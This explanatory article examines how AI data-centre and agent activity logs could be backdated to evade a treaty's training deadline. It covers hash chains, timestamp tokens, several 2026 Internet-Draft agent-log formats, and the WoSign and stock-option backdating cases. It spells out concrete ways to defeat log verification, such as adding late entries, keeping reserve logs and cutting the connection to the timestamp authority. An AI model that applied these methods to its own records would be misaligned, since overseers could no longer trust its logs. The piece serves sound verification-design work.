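# Trusted time sources and the backdating of AI activity logs

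## What is backdating, and why does a treaty deadline invite it?

Backdating means making a record or an event appear earlier than it was, and forward-dating means making it appear later. Both are older than computers. Inventors who might have to prove when they had an idea kept a laboratory notebook with sewn, numbered pages, left no page blank, and had a notary stamp it at intervals. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), on which much later work on digital timestamping builds, compares that notebook with a computer file. Inserting a page into a sewn binding leaves traces, whereas a file can be edited without leaving any.

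The activity logs of AI data centres are files of this kind. They list which jobs ran on which chips, such as the training of a new model or the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own by using software tools. The operator, the organisation that runs the data centre, normally writes the log and controls the clocks that date it. The operator has little reason to falsify the date when nothing depends on it. A legal deadline creates a reason, because a training run that would be lawful before the deadline is forbidden after it.

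Draft treaties on AI already contain such lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training). AIs created before the agreement enters into force may be trained further, in runs of up to 10²³ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to figures cited in the paper. A model of that size would count as a legacy system if it existed before the agreement entered into force, but training it a month later would be a violation.

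No such treaty is in force as of early December 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an earlier draft, which also remained a proposal. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged the United States and China to slow down, but neither president seemed interested, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). The two governments did agree that month to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a statement, the leaders of 21 other countries and the European Commission went further and called for mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

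At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their agreement on AI was that humans should take part in military decisions that use it, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no limit on training. On 2 December, in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) was still calling for a global agreement and asking who would monitor it.

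### Hashes, chains and log heads

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. A hash is easy to compute, but with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. A verifier (whoever checks the operator's records against the rules) can therefore hold the hash of a secret training log for a year, learn practically nothing from it, and then check that the log the operator discloses is the same one.

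A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and that anyone can check with a matching public key. It identifies the signer, but it is just as valid if the signer typed a false date into the message.

To protect a whole log, designers link its entries into a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, does it like this:

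$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the body of record number *i* (the time, the action, the authority the agent acted under, and the outcome), $H$ is the hash function, and the bars mean "joined to". If someone changes record 500, hash 500 and every hash after it change. The latest hash, called the log head, is a single value that fixes the whole content of the log up to that point.

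A Merkle tree can also produce a log head. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. This value, called the root, can serve as the log head. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator only needs to show the entry and the few neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, which number 20 for a log of about a million entries. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) describes users of a timestamping service checking their documents this way against a root the service has published.

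Suppose a verifier receives a log head today for a log that covers last year. The chain proves the order of the entries and that nobody has altered, dropped or inserted one since the operator computed that head, but it doesn't show when the operator computed it. The hash function treats the time in each record like any other text. An operator who wants a different history can therefore write new entries with any dates it likes and compute a new, valid chain from the beginning, which takes seconds on a laptop for a million short entries. Only somebody who had kept the old head could tell that there had been another log.

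In June 2026 Sahir, the developer of Sasana, an open-source tool for auditing AI sessions, showed that a backdated log can pass the tool's own integrity check. The test in *Your tamper-evident log can still be backdated. Here's what closes that* used a log written in 2026, in which the start of an agent session, the call to the model and the end of the session were all timestamped midnight on 1 January 2020. Sasana found no errors in the hash chain, structure or completeness and reported the log as "intact", although a session that includes a call to a model can hardly last zero seconds. The tool did add the label "non-authoritative evidence", meaning that no outsider vouches for the times.

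This result comes from one developer and one tool, and the article goes on to recommend the tool's remedy, a signed token from an outside timestamp authority. But the result isn't specific to Sasana, because any program that only recomputes hashes will pass such a log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) accordingly treats the two problems separately, using a Merkle-tree log to expose later deletions and changes and a different check to establish that the timestamp came from a trusted authority.

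### Two bounds on a date

Evidence about a record's date sets an earliest or latest possible time for it. A not-after bound is evidence that the record existed by a given time. The operator gets one by sending the record's hash to somebody it does not control, who notes when it arrived. This blocks backdating because an operator who writes a record on 9 January cannot get evidence from an honest outsider that it existed on 20 December.

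A not-before bound is evidence that a record was made no earlier than a given time. It requires the record to contain something nobody could have known sooner, such as that day's winning lottery numbers. This blocks forward-dating, since a record the operator finished in December cannot contain numbers drawn in January.

Both bounds guard against backdating only if the rules require the operator to supply them. An operator that has backdated a record will not volunteer a not-before bound, though it may supply one by accident. If a log dated December names a software version first released on 4 January, that alone shows the log was backdated. A missing not-after bound is weaker evidence, because an honest operator may never have sent its hashes to anyone. The operator cannot fix this later, because a not-after bound for December has to be obtained in December. The arrangements for collecting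 these bounds must therefore be running before the deadline.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) contains a small real case. The researchers wanted to show that they had fixed their plans before seeing any results, so they hashed the plan and scripts for each step and used OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, to get a not-after bound. For four steps, the Bitcoin block came before the first results, and any reader can confirm the order. For three others, it came between 5 and 22 minutes after the first results, so the order rests only on the researchers' own logs, as the paper states. The delay may well be innocent, since Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes, but the timestamps can't prove that those three plans came before the results.

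*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes the same kind of anchoring for the records of AI agents, to guard against organisations that alter or delete their logs after an incident. Unlike an incident, a treaty deadline is known in advance, which helps anyone who plans to cheat.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical example, a treaty bans starting any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP from 1 January 2028, 00:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the international civil time scale), but exempts runs already begun. A laboratory starts such a run on 9 January and claims that it started on 20 December, so it needs to backdate the start by 20 days.

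Some arithmetic shows how much that involves. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100 chip as their yardstick, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If the laboratory has 10,000 of them and they run at half their peak, 10²⁵ FLOP takes a little over 23 days. The real run lasts from 9 January to about 1 February, and the run on paper lasts from 20 December to about 12 January. To make the paper version hold, the laboratory would have to falsify:

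- the log entry for the start and the times in the entries that follow, with all the hashes that depend on them;
- the job scheduler's queue, and the dates on the checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model that the software saves at intervals);
- the record of what the chips really did between 20 December and 9 January, which is 4.8 million chip-hours of other work that now has to disappear;
- an invented use for another 4.8 million chip-hours at the far end, when the chips were still training and the paper run was already over;
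- readings from power meters, cooling systems and network equipment in the building;
- staff messages, shift rosters and door records, together with the memories of everyone who was there;
- anything that outsiders hold, such as the electricity company's meter data or a log head that the laboratory has already sent to someone.

Most of this sits on machines that the laboratory owns, where altering it is tedious but possible. The people and the outside records are harder to manage. The laboratory could also tell an easier lie, claiming that the run began on 20 December with a trivial amount of training and that the real work came later. It would then have to change almost nothing in December's chip-hour records, and would need little more than one false entry and a matching early checkpoint.

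The incentive reverses when a moratorium ends. Suppose the invented treaty expires on 1 January 2030 and a laboratory starts a forbidden run on 10 December 2029. The laboratory now wants the start to look later than it was. A not-after bound does not prevent this, and even a not-before bound on the record may not. The laboratory can wait until January, write its start entry then, and include that day's lottery numbers in it. The numbers would correctly show that the entry was written no earlier than that day, even though the run began in December.

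### The event, the entry and the published head

That trick works because a claim such as "the run started on 3 January" can refer to any of three dates: the date of the event, when the chips begin to train; the date of the log entry, when software or a person records the event; or the date the log head is published, when a value that covers the entry reaches somebody outside the operator's control.

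In an honest log, an event, its entry and the publication of the log follow one another closely. Training starts at 14:00, the entry appears a second later, and the operator publishes the day's log head at midnight. An outsider sees only the publication. Because the head fixes everything in the log, the outsider can tell that the entry existed by midnight, but the operator could still have rewritten it at any time before then. If the operator publishes weekly, it has up to a week to rewrite entries, and if it first publishes a head on 10 January, it can revise the whole of December until then. In *Mandato*, the operator seals batches of records at periodic checkpoints and gets each checkpoint timestamped from outside, but the times of individual records within a batch still come from the operator's own clock.

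Evidence of when a log entry was made does not automatically show when the event it records happened. Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that if any amount of time may pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp shows only that the document is at least as old as the stamp. When stamping is part of the act itself, however, they noted that the stamp sets both an earliest and a latest time for the act. Their example was a telephone switch that cannot put through the next call until it has received linking data from the previous one.

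A laboratory can also log events before they happen. If it anticipates the deadline, it could write start entries in December for five runs it has not begun, publish the log head on time, and begin the runs in January. Each entry's not-after bound would be genuine, even though the run had not started when the entry was written.

### What verification proposals ask logs to show

Researchers on AI verification want logs chiefly to account for chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms the registry, partly by re-running a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The paper also suggests that individual chips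 occasionally save snapshots of their memory, or hashes of them, ideally signed by the chip itself, and estimates that this is one to five years off.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are reported truthfully and follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Logs, including records that chips keep of their own activity, serve mainly to test the declarations. The paper cautions that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

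These verification methods rely on dates that they don't establish themselves. A re-run can confirm that certain code and data produce a certain model, but not whether the original job ran in December or January. A verifier can use chip-hours to calculate the most training that could have happened in January only if it knows which hours fell in January. A signed snapshot identifies the chip, but its timestamp still depends on a clock.

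Once a treaty's inspectors are in place, they can supply much of the missing evidence in person. The draft by Scher and colleagues obliges states to report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Those inspectors can confirm when such a run began. If a run supposedly began the month before they arrived, the only evidence of its date is the operator's log, unless an outside party was already keeping the log heads.

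## Has backdating across a deadline happened, and what stopped it?

No AI treaty has yet set a deadline for anyone to evade, so the evidence has to come from other fields. In 2016 a company that sells security certificates for websites issued certificates of a banned type and dated them before the ban. Around 2000, many American companies backdated stock options to days when their share price had been low. The options had no single cut-off date, but thousands of records show what happened when regulators shortened the time allowed for reporting them.

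### WoSign and the end of SHA-1

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, it checks the site's certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Certificate authorities issue these files, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. To sign a certificate, an authority first hashes it, and many authorities used SHA-1, a hash function that was no longer secure. In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers set common rules, banned authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates starting 1 January 2016.

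Each certificate carries a "notBefore" date, when its validity begins. The issuing authority chooses this date, and the cryptography does not tie it to the day of signing. Browsers still used it to enforce the ban, rejecting SHA-1 certificates dated 1 January 2016 or later. An authority could therefore evade the ban in March 2016 by dating a new certificate December 2015.

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdated certificates across a deadline. The first evidence came from StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought without telling the browser makers. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a researcher changed one parameter in a request to StartCom's new certificate service in July 2016 and received two SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015.

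Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, then looked for others in public archives of certificates. It reported its findings in *WoSign and StartCom*, which its lead investigator, Gervase Markham, announced on 26 September 2016. Mozilla found 939 SHA-1 certificates made with a WoSign template that gave every certificate the same expiry time. WoSign's staff evidently approved these by hand, because nearly all the dates fell on Chinese working days and nearly all the times fell in office hours, with a visible lunch break. The exceptions were 62 certificates dated Sunday 20 December 2015, at times spread over the whole 24 hours. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that staff had worked all 24 hours that Sunday to approve a record number of requests.

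Six of the 62 certificates also contained a date that WoSign had not written. In a system called Certificate Transparency, an authority sends the contents of a new certificate to a public log, which returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a dated promise to include the certificate. The authority usually embeds the SCT in the certificate before signing it, so it must have signed the certificate after the log issued the SCT. WoSign had issued 898 certificates with embedded SCTs. In most of them, the SCT and the notBefore date were less than three hours apart. The gap was 10 to 28 days in the six certificates and at most 51 hours in all the others.

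Three of those six SCTs dated from 31 December 2015, so those certificates were backdated but may still have been permitted. Only the other three came with cryptographic proof that WoSign had signed them after the deadline. Few certificates had SCTs because Google then required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority checks the company behind the site.

The rest of the case was circumstantial, though some of it was strong. Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. A replacement from StartCom appeared in a public log the next day. It was also dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was down for an upgrade. If that date was true, Tyro had ordered the certificate six months early, from an authority it had never used, and left it idle until the old one was about to expire. Mozilla found it more plausible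 that Tyro had run out of time in May. There was a lawful route, since in February the browser makers had reluctantly agreed to a public request from Worldpay, another payments company, for an exception covering eight SHA-1 certificates.

WoSign at first denied backdating. In its September report it blamed a software bug for the six certificates with SCTs and called 47 others normal orders. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body. Mozilla kept a running list and put the total at probably 67.

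Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, which had missed several of WoSign's problems. Google set the same cut-off for Chrome and kept trusting older certificates only if they met its logging policy or belonged to known customers (Whalley, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016). WoSign's chief executive, who had approved the backdating, lost his post, according to SecurityWeek's *WoSign Changes Leadership Due to Certificate Incidents*.

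Mozilla's new cut-off still used the notBefore date, which WoSign wrote. Mozilla acknowledged that WoSign could backdate its way around this too, so it relied on a threat to immediately and permanently stop trusting both companies if anyone found further backdating, however they found it.

### Cut-off dates taken from a public log

Browser makers could guard against backdating better once certificate logging became general. Chrome extended its logging requirement to all certificates dated 1 May 2018 or later, according to a message on the CA/Browser Forum mailing list (2018). That rule also relied on the notBefore date. But certificates expire, and since 2020 none may be valid for more than 398 days, so the older unlogged ones have dropped out of use.

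In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American certificate authority. The reason was six years of compliance failures, not backdating, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). The original announcement, quoted in Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store will Affect the Internet*, covered certificates whose earliest SCT was dated after 31 October 2024. Google later moved the cut-off to the end of 11 November to match a Chrome release.

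Chrome calls this kind of rule SCTNotAfter. If at least one SCT in an Entrust certificate predates the cut-off, the certificate works until it expires. Otherwise the visitor sees a full-page warning. Entrust could still write any notBefore date, but to pass off a December certificate as an October one, it would have needed an SCT from October, which only a log could sign.

In the WoSign case, the SCT showed the earliest date the certificate could have been signed, because WoSign could not have embedded a January timestamp in a certificate it signed in December. For Entrust, the SCT instead gives a latest date for the certificate's contents, because the log must have received them by the cut-off.

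This moves the trust from the authority to the log. In a Mozilla discussion about adding a similar check to Firefox, one engineer warned that a browser needs a fixed set of recognised logs, since otherwise an authority can easily attach a backdated SCT. A recognised log could also backdate an SCT. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) acknowledges this but reports no evidence that any log has done so. Chrome requires only one SCT to predate the cut-off, so one backdating log would be enough. The article proposes requiring every SCT in the certificate to predate the cut-off, so that several logs would have to backdate their SCTs.

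### Stock options dated in hindsight

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. American companies usually set that price at the market price on the day of the grant, partly because accounting and tax rules favoured it. Suppose a share costs $20 on 3 June and $30 on 28 June, when the company decides to grant an executive an option. If the company dates the paperwork 3 June, the executive immediately gains $10 a share, while the company's accounts show an option with no built-in gain.

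Peregrine Systems, a software company, controlled the dates of its own stock option grants. The administrator of its option plan looked back over the months between board meetings and picked the day with the lowest share price as the grant date. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, alleged that Peregrine had understated its expenses by about $90 million as a result.

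Slow reporting made it easy to backdate stock options. Before 29 August 2002, executives could report a grant as late as 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, so a grant made early in the year could stay unreported for over 13 months. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then shortened the deadline to two business days after the grant.

Erik Lie, a finance researcher at the University of Iowa, found evidence of stock option backdating in share prices. His 2005 study covered 5,977 option grants to chief executives. On average, the shares did unusually badly just before the stated grant date and unusually well just after it. Executives might have timed grants to come before good news, but the same dip and recovery appeared in the part of the returns explained by market-wide movements. Lie concluded that somebody must have chosen the dates afterwards, unless executives could forecast the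 market.

The new rule let Lie and his colleague Randall Heron test this. If executives were timing grants or news, faster reporting should not change the pattern. Heron and Lie's *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* reports that, among large companies, the average abnormal return (the return beyond what a standard model predicts) on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% before the rule to 0.27% after it. The pattern disappeared for grants reported within one day and grew stronger with longer delays.

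Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was. For each grant they subtracted the share's return over the 20 trading days before the stated date from its return over the 20 days after. With an honest date, the difference should be negative about half the time. They assumed that it is always positive for a manipulated grant. If a fraction $p$ of grants is manipulated, the fraction $q$ with a negative difference is therefore

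$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-2q.$$

Of the 39,888 grants in their sample, about 43% had a negative difference, which puts the manipulated share at roughly 14% (13.6% on the unrounded figures). As a check, they assigned random grant dates to the same companies, and the excess of positive differences disappeared.

They then narrowed the sample to grants that were worth backdating and possible to backdate, meaning those priced at the market and not made on the same date every year:

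| Grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Dated before 29 August 2002 | 13,828 | 23.0% |
| Dated from 29 August 2002 | 6,494 | 10.0% |
| Of these, filed within two business days | 5,002 | 7.0% |
| Of these, filed late | 1,492 | 19.9% |

So manipulation fell by more than half overall, but it stayed close to the old level among grants filed late. Late filings made up 23% of grants under the new rule and, by the same figures, about 46% of the manipulated ones.

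The method cannot identify any particular backdated grant, and it also counts other tricks, such as granting options just before good news. Those tricks seem to have been rare, since the estimate for grants filed within one day is only 0.3% in the full sample. It is harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused, because it came soon after Enron collapsed, when investors were watching executives more closely. Heron and Lie reply that closer scrutiny would not explain the gap between prompt and late filers. That is fair, but companies that meant to backdate had a reason to file late, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of delay alone.

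Executives faced little penalty for filing late. Heron and Lie found no formal criteria for punishing it beyond a disclosure in the company's own reports, and a specialist they quote said the SEC had brought no case over late filing alone since 2001. The University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options* describes a larger study, of more than 638,000 grants up to the end of 2004, in which about 10% of executives reported more than a month late. Still, the share of grants filed on time in Heron and Lie's sample rose from 66% in the last months of 2002 to 87% in 2005.

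### How much room a reporting delay leaves

Both cases suggest that prompt disclosure to an outsider limits backdating to the length of the reporting delay. A company that files two days after the real grant can move the date back by two days at most, though even that could still benefit the company. Heron and Lie estimated that 11.8% of grants filed exactly two days after the stated date were manipulated, comparing returns over two days instead of 20.

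The same limit applies to AI logs. If the invented laboratory had been required to publish a log head every week, it could not have waited until 9 January to insert a start entry for 20 December.

This limit holds only if late disclosure has consequences. An option reported 40 days late was still valid, and more than a fifth of the grants in the table missed the SEC's deadline. Chrome did not accept an Entrust certificate that reached the logs late. The Chrome rule looks like the better model for a treaty, although it is harsh on an operator who misses the deadline because of a network failure.

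Much of this enforcement power is missing between rival states. Browser makers could stop trusting WoSign's certificates on their own authority, and Mozilla refused WoSign's proposal that it be limited to the Chinese market. The SEC had legal power over the companies it regulated, though it seldom used that power against late filers. No body has comparable power over both the United States and China, and a government that dislikes a finding can leave the treaty.

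The investigators also had plenty of data that the suspects could not alter, namely public archives of certificates and share prices from the exchanges. Training logs, by contrast, are secret, and a treaty might cover only a dozen large runs a year. With ten honest grants, Heron and Lie's formula would have a standard error of about 32 percentage points, which is too large for it to be useful. WoSign also carelessly gave 62 records the same Sunday date, a mistake that a state agency backdating a run would be unlikely to make.

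A certificate is created when the authority signs it, and a grant is a decision on paper, so dating the record comes close to dating the event. Training a model is a physical process that a log only describes, and it leaves nothing like the decay products that help inspectors date nuclear material. The effect of backdating could also last longer, because a certificate backdated to before a cut-off expires within 398 days, while a model that passes as older than the treaty could stay lawful for as long as the treaty lasts.

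## How does a timestamp authority date a record?

Chrome could enforce its Entrust cut-off because outside logs had dated the certificates. A timestamp authority offers a similar service for any file. It signs the file's hash and the current time together, which gives the file a not-after bound. The usual format is RFC 3161, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical rules for the internet. In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) list uses that include recording when someone submitted a document before a critical deadline and dating log entries.

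### From request to token

For an AI log, the exchange would go like this:

1. The operator hashes the record and sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function. It can add a nonce, a fresh random number. The request contains neither the record nor the operator's name.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length and does not examine it further. It should refuse if it knows that the hash function is weak.
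3. The authority returns a timestamp token, a signed statement that contains the hash, the time in UTC, a serial number it never reuses and the identifier of the policy it works under. If the operator sent a nonce, the token repeats it.
4. The operator checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, then stores the token with the record. The nonce shows that the answer is new and not a replay of an old one.
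5. Months later, a verifier hashes the record again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature against its certificate. It also checks whether anyone has revoked that certificate.

The token may also include the accuracy of its time. If the time is $t$ and the accuracy is $a$, the authority made the token between $t-a$ and $t+a$. A token dated 23:59:59 on 31 December with an accuracy of two seconds therefore doesn't prove that the record existed before midnight. The order of two tokens is certain only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, unless the same authority issued both and guarantees the order of its tokens. A few seconds could matter for a single action by an agent, though they hardly matter for a training run that lasts weeks.

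The authority never sees the record, so an operator can have two incompatible logs stamped in December, one that includes a run and one that doesn't, and decide in January which to show. Both tokens would be genuine. A treaty would therefore have to make operators send every log head to the verifier as well, so that they cannot keep a second log in reserve.

### Stamping before or after signing

Operators often sign their records too, and the order of signing and stamping changes what the token proves. Some newer logs use COSE, a compact format for signed messages. In February 2026, the IETF published RFC 9921, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, by Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert. It defines how a COSE message carries an RFC 3161 token and allows signing and stamping in either order.

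If the operator signs the record first, it sends the authority a hash of the signature and attaches the token outside the signed part of the message. The token shows that the signature and the record it covers existed by the stated time. But anyone who handles the file can remove or replace the token.

If the operator stamps first, it sends a hash of the record to the timestamp authority, puts the returned token inside the part it will sign, and then signs. Nobody can remove the token without breaking the signature, so this order suits public registries that store only the signed part. The token shows that the record existed by the stamped time, but the signature could have been added a minute or a year later. For the signature, the token sets only the earliest possible date, as did the timestamps that WoSign embedded in its certificates.

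A timestamp token can cover a record's content or the signature on it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that software which confuses the two could rely on an older token over the content and accept a signature made with a revoked key. Suppose a treaty required an inspector to sign a run's start entry by 31 December. A token from 20 December that covers only the entry's text would not show that the inspector had signed in time. The verifier would need a token that covers the inspector's signature.

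If an attacker controls the signer's clock but not the authority's, the false clock makes no difference, because verifiers rely on the time in the token. An attacker who controls the verifier's clock can make a valid token fail its check, which blocks the evidence without producing a false date.

### Tokens at the start and end of an agent session

Sahir showed that a session dated 2020 could pass the integrity check, then described how Sasana uses a timestamp token. When a session opens, Sasana writes a start entry and sends its hash to FreeTSA, a free timestamp authority in Germany. It adds the token FreeTSA returns to the entry and computes the entry's hash again, because a token can't cover the final hash of the entry that contains it. Every later entry chains from the new hash.

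Suppose the invented treaty also forbids a certain kind of agent activity from 1 January 2028. A session opens at 14:00 on 30 December 2027 and gets its token. The agent does this on 9 January, and the operator backdates the entry to 31 December.

The hash of that entry depends on the token, so the operator cannot have computed it before 14:00 on 30 December. This not-before bound does not stop the operator from adding the entry on 9 January. The chain is intact and the token is genuine, but the entry's date is false. Sahir writes that rebuilding the log for a different time would require forging the authority's signature. That is true for moving the whole session to a time before the token, but not for adding entries late.

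Only a token over the final log head limits how late the entries can be. If the start token has time $t_0$ and accuracy $a_0$, and the end token has $t_1$ and $a_1$, then the time $w_i$ at which the operator wrote any entry after the first satisfies

$$t_0 - a_0 \;\le\; w_i \;\le\; t_1 + a_1.$$

An end token from 18:00 on 31 December proves that the operator wrote every entry before the deadline. If the token is instead from 9 January, the window is ten days long and the operator has no proof of its December date.

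Long sessions need intermediate tokens, perhaps one every hour, to keep that window short. These take little storage: the token in Sahir's test was 4,633 bytes, so a year of hourly tokens would take up about 41 megabytes.

### What the 2026 drafts for agent logs require

In 2026, several developers proposed log formats for AI agents to the IETF as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months at most. These drafts are not standards, so no operator has to follow them, and the IETF's standard notice allows people to cite them only as work in progress.

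The drafts differ in how they date records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) makes an outside timestamp optional. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) requires an independent custodian to receive and sign for each record. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) relies on the times the agent's own software reports.

| Draft | Outside evidence of time | Status of this version in early December 2026 |
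|---|---|---|
| Sharif | RFC 3161 token, optional | Current until 19 February 2027 |
| Emirdag | Custodian's signed time of admission, required | Expired 15 October 2026 |
| Stone | None built in; advises adding RFC 3161 where trusted time is needed | Expired in September 2026 |

Sharif's draft states that timestamps "MUST NOT be backdated", but the accompanying test only checks that no entry is dated earlier than the one before it. A log in which every entry has the same false date would therefore pass. Operators must also synchronise their clocks and raise an alert if the clocks drift by more than 100 milliseconds. This detects a faulty clock but not an operator who enters a false date.

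Sharif recommends an outside token only for the top two of five trust levels, which mainly rank how firmly an agent has proved its identity. The draft lists eight checks for validating software to run, but the token isn't among them, and the draft doesn't specify which hash the token should cover. Sharif estimates that a request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is too slow for stamping each action of a busy agent, and recommends stamping actions in batches.

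Emirdag's draft is the strictest of the three. For each record, the operator supplies the time of the action and the time the logging software captured it. The custodian must reject a record submitted more than 300 seconds after the stated capture time. If it admits the record, it issues a receipt with its own time of admission. But the stated time of the action only has to be no later than the capture time. On 9 January, an operator could submit a record with an accurate capture time and an action dated 20 December, and the rules would allow it. The 20-day gap would at least be plain from the receipt, so a verifier should rely on the custodian's time and treat the action's time as the operator's claim.

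Stone's draft is designed to let anyone check a log without contacting a server or an authority, and it lists trusted time among the things it does not prove. Adding an RFC 3161 token, as Stone advises, would not fully solve the problem, because each entry's hash covers seven fields, including the tool's name, the cost and the time, but not the agent's inputs and outputs. An operator could get a genuine token in December and still rewrite in January what the agent had received and produced.

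### When the authority is unreachable

If Sasana cannot reach the authority, it keeps logging without a token, and its checking program later marks the time check as "skipped" instead of failing the session. That is reasonable for a developer's tool, but under a treaty it would let operators, who control their own networks, cut the connection whenever they wanted time to rewrite the log. Sasana's built-in check also compares only the hash in the token and does not verify the authority's signature, so a forged token with the right hash would pass. Sahir points out that the full check requires OpenSSL, a separate program.

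The opposite rule, under which agents and training runs must stop when no token arrives, closes the loophole. But any fault at the authority would then halt the data centre, and whoever ran the authority could halt it on purpose. Emirdag's 300-second limit comes close to this rule because it makes no exception for outages. After a ten-minute break in the connection, the custodian would have to reject the records from the first five minutes and, because the numbering may not have gaps, everything after them. An honest operator that had kept its agent running could then only leave out records or misstate when it captured them.

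A treaty would do better to let the operator continue its hash chain during the outage and get a token for the current log head as soon as the connection returns. That token covers all the records written in the meantime, but dates them only to within the outage. If the connection fails from 22:00 on 31 December until 03:00, the operator can't prove that records from the last two hours of the year were written before midnight, but the rest of its log is unaffected. It can reduce that risk by using several authorities, and a simultaneous failure of all of them would deserve an inspector's attention.

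### Dishonest authorities and stolen keys

A token is only as reliable as the authority that signs it. If the authority agrees in January to sign a token dated December, that token looks exactly like a correctly dated one. Emirdag calls collusion between the operator and the custodian the fundamental limit of any two-party evidence system.

RFC 3161 (Adams et al.) allows an organisation to run a timestamp authority for its own internal use, so the organisation that keeps a log could also timestamp it. It leaves each authority to set its own policy for operating safely. A treaty would therefore have to name the acceptable authorities in advance.

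Using several authorities makes collusion harder. *Disposable Key Trusted Timestamping Design* (Todd, 2017) suggests requiring tokens from a minimum number of signers and accepting the latest time among them. If a treaty names three authorities and requires tokens from two, an operator has to corrupt two of them to backdate a record, while an honest operator can still get a record timestamped when one is offline. Authorities can also link their tokens and publish the result, which makes it harder to insert a false token later.

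A thief who steals an honest authority's signing key can produce tokens for any past date. Genuine tokens signed with that key then lose their value, because the signature no longer distinguishes them from forgeries. A state could therefore also steal a key to discredit a rival's evidence. Adams and colleagues mention that genuine tokens can still be identified using the authority's own record of every token it has issued, or a second token from another authority. The record helps only if the thief could not alter it.

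When a timestamp authority retires a key that nobody has stolen, it revokes the key's certificate and should give a reason. If the reason is a permitted one, such as the end of the service, tokens issued before the revocation remain valid. If the authority gives no reason, verifiers must treat every token signed with that key as invalid.

Todd's design limits the damage from key theft by using many short-lived keys. The authority prepares the keys, each valid for a fixed interval, and publishes a Merkle root that commits to all of them. It deletes each secret key when its interval ends, so a thief who breaks in on 9 January would find no key that can sign for December. The proof attached to each timestamp would be about one kilobyte with a new key every second, or about half that with a new key every 18 hours. But outsiders cannot check that the authority deleted its keys, so the design does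 not protect against an authority that secretly keeps copies.

### Audits and liability under EU law

Some legal systems add rules that RFC 3161 leaves out. The EU's eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2014, defines a "qualified" electronic timestamp, which only a provider under official supervision can issue. The provider must use an accurate time source linked to UTC and pass an outside audit at least every two years. If a customer suffers damage, courts throughout the EU must presume that the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise. They must also presume that the date is accurate and the data unaltered, so anyone who disputes the token has to bring evidence.

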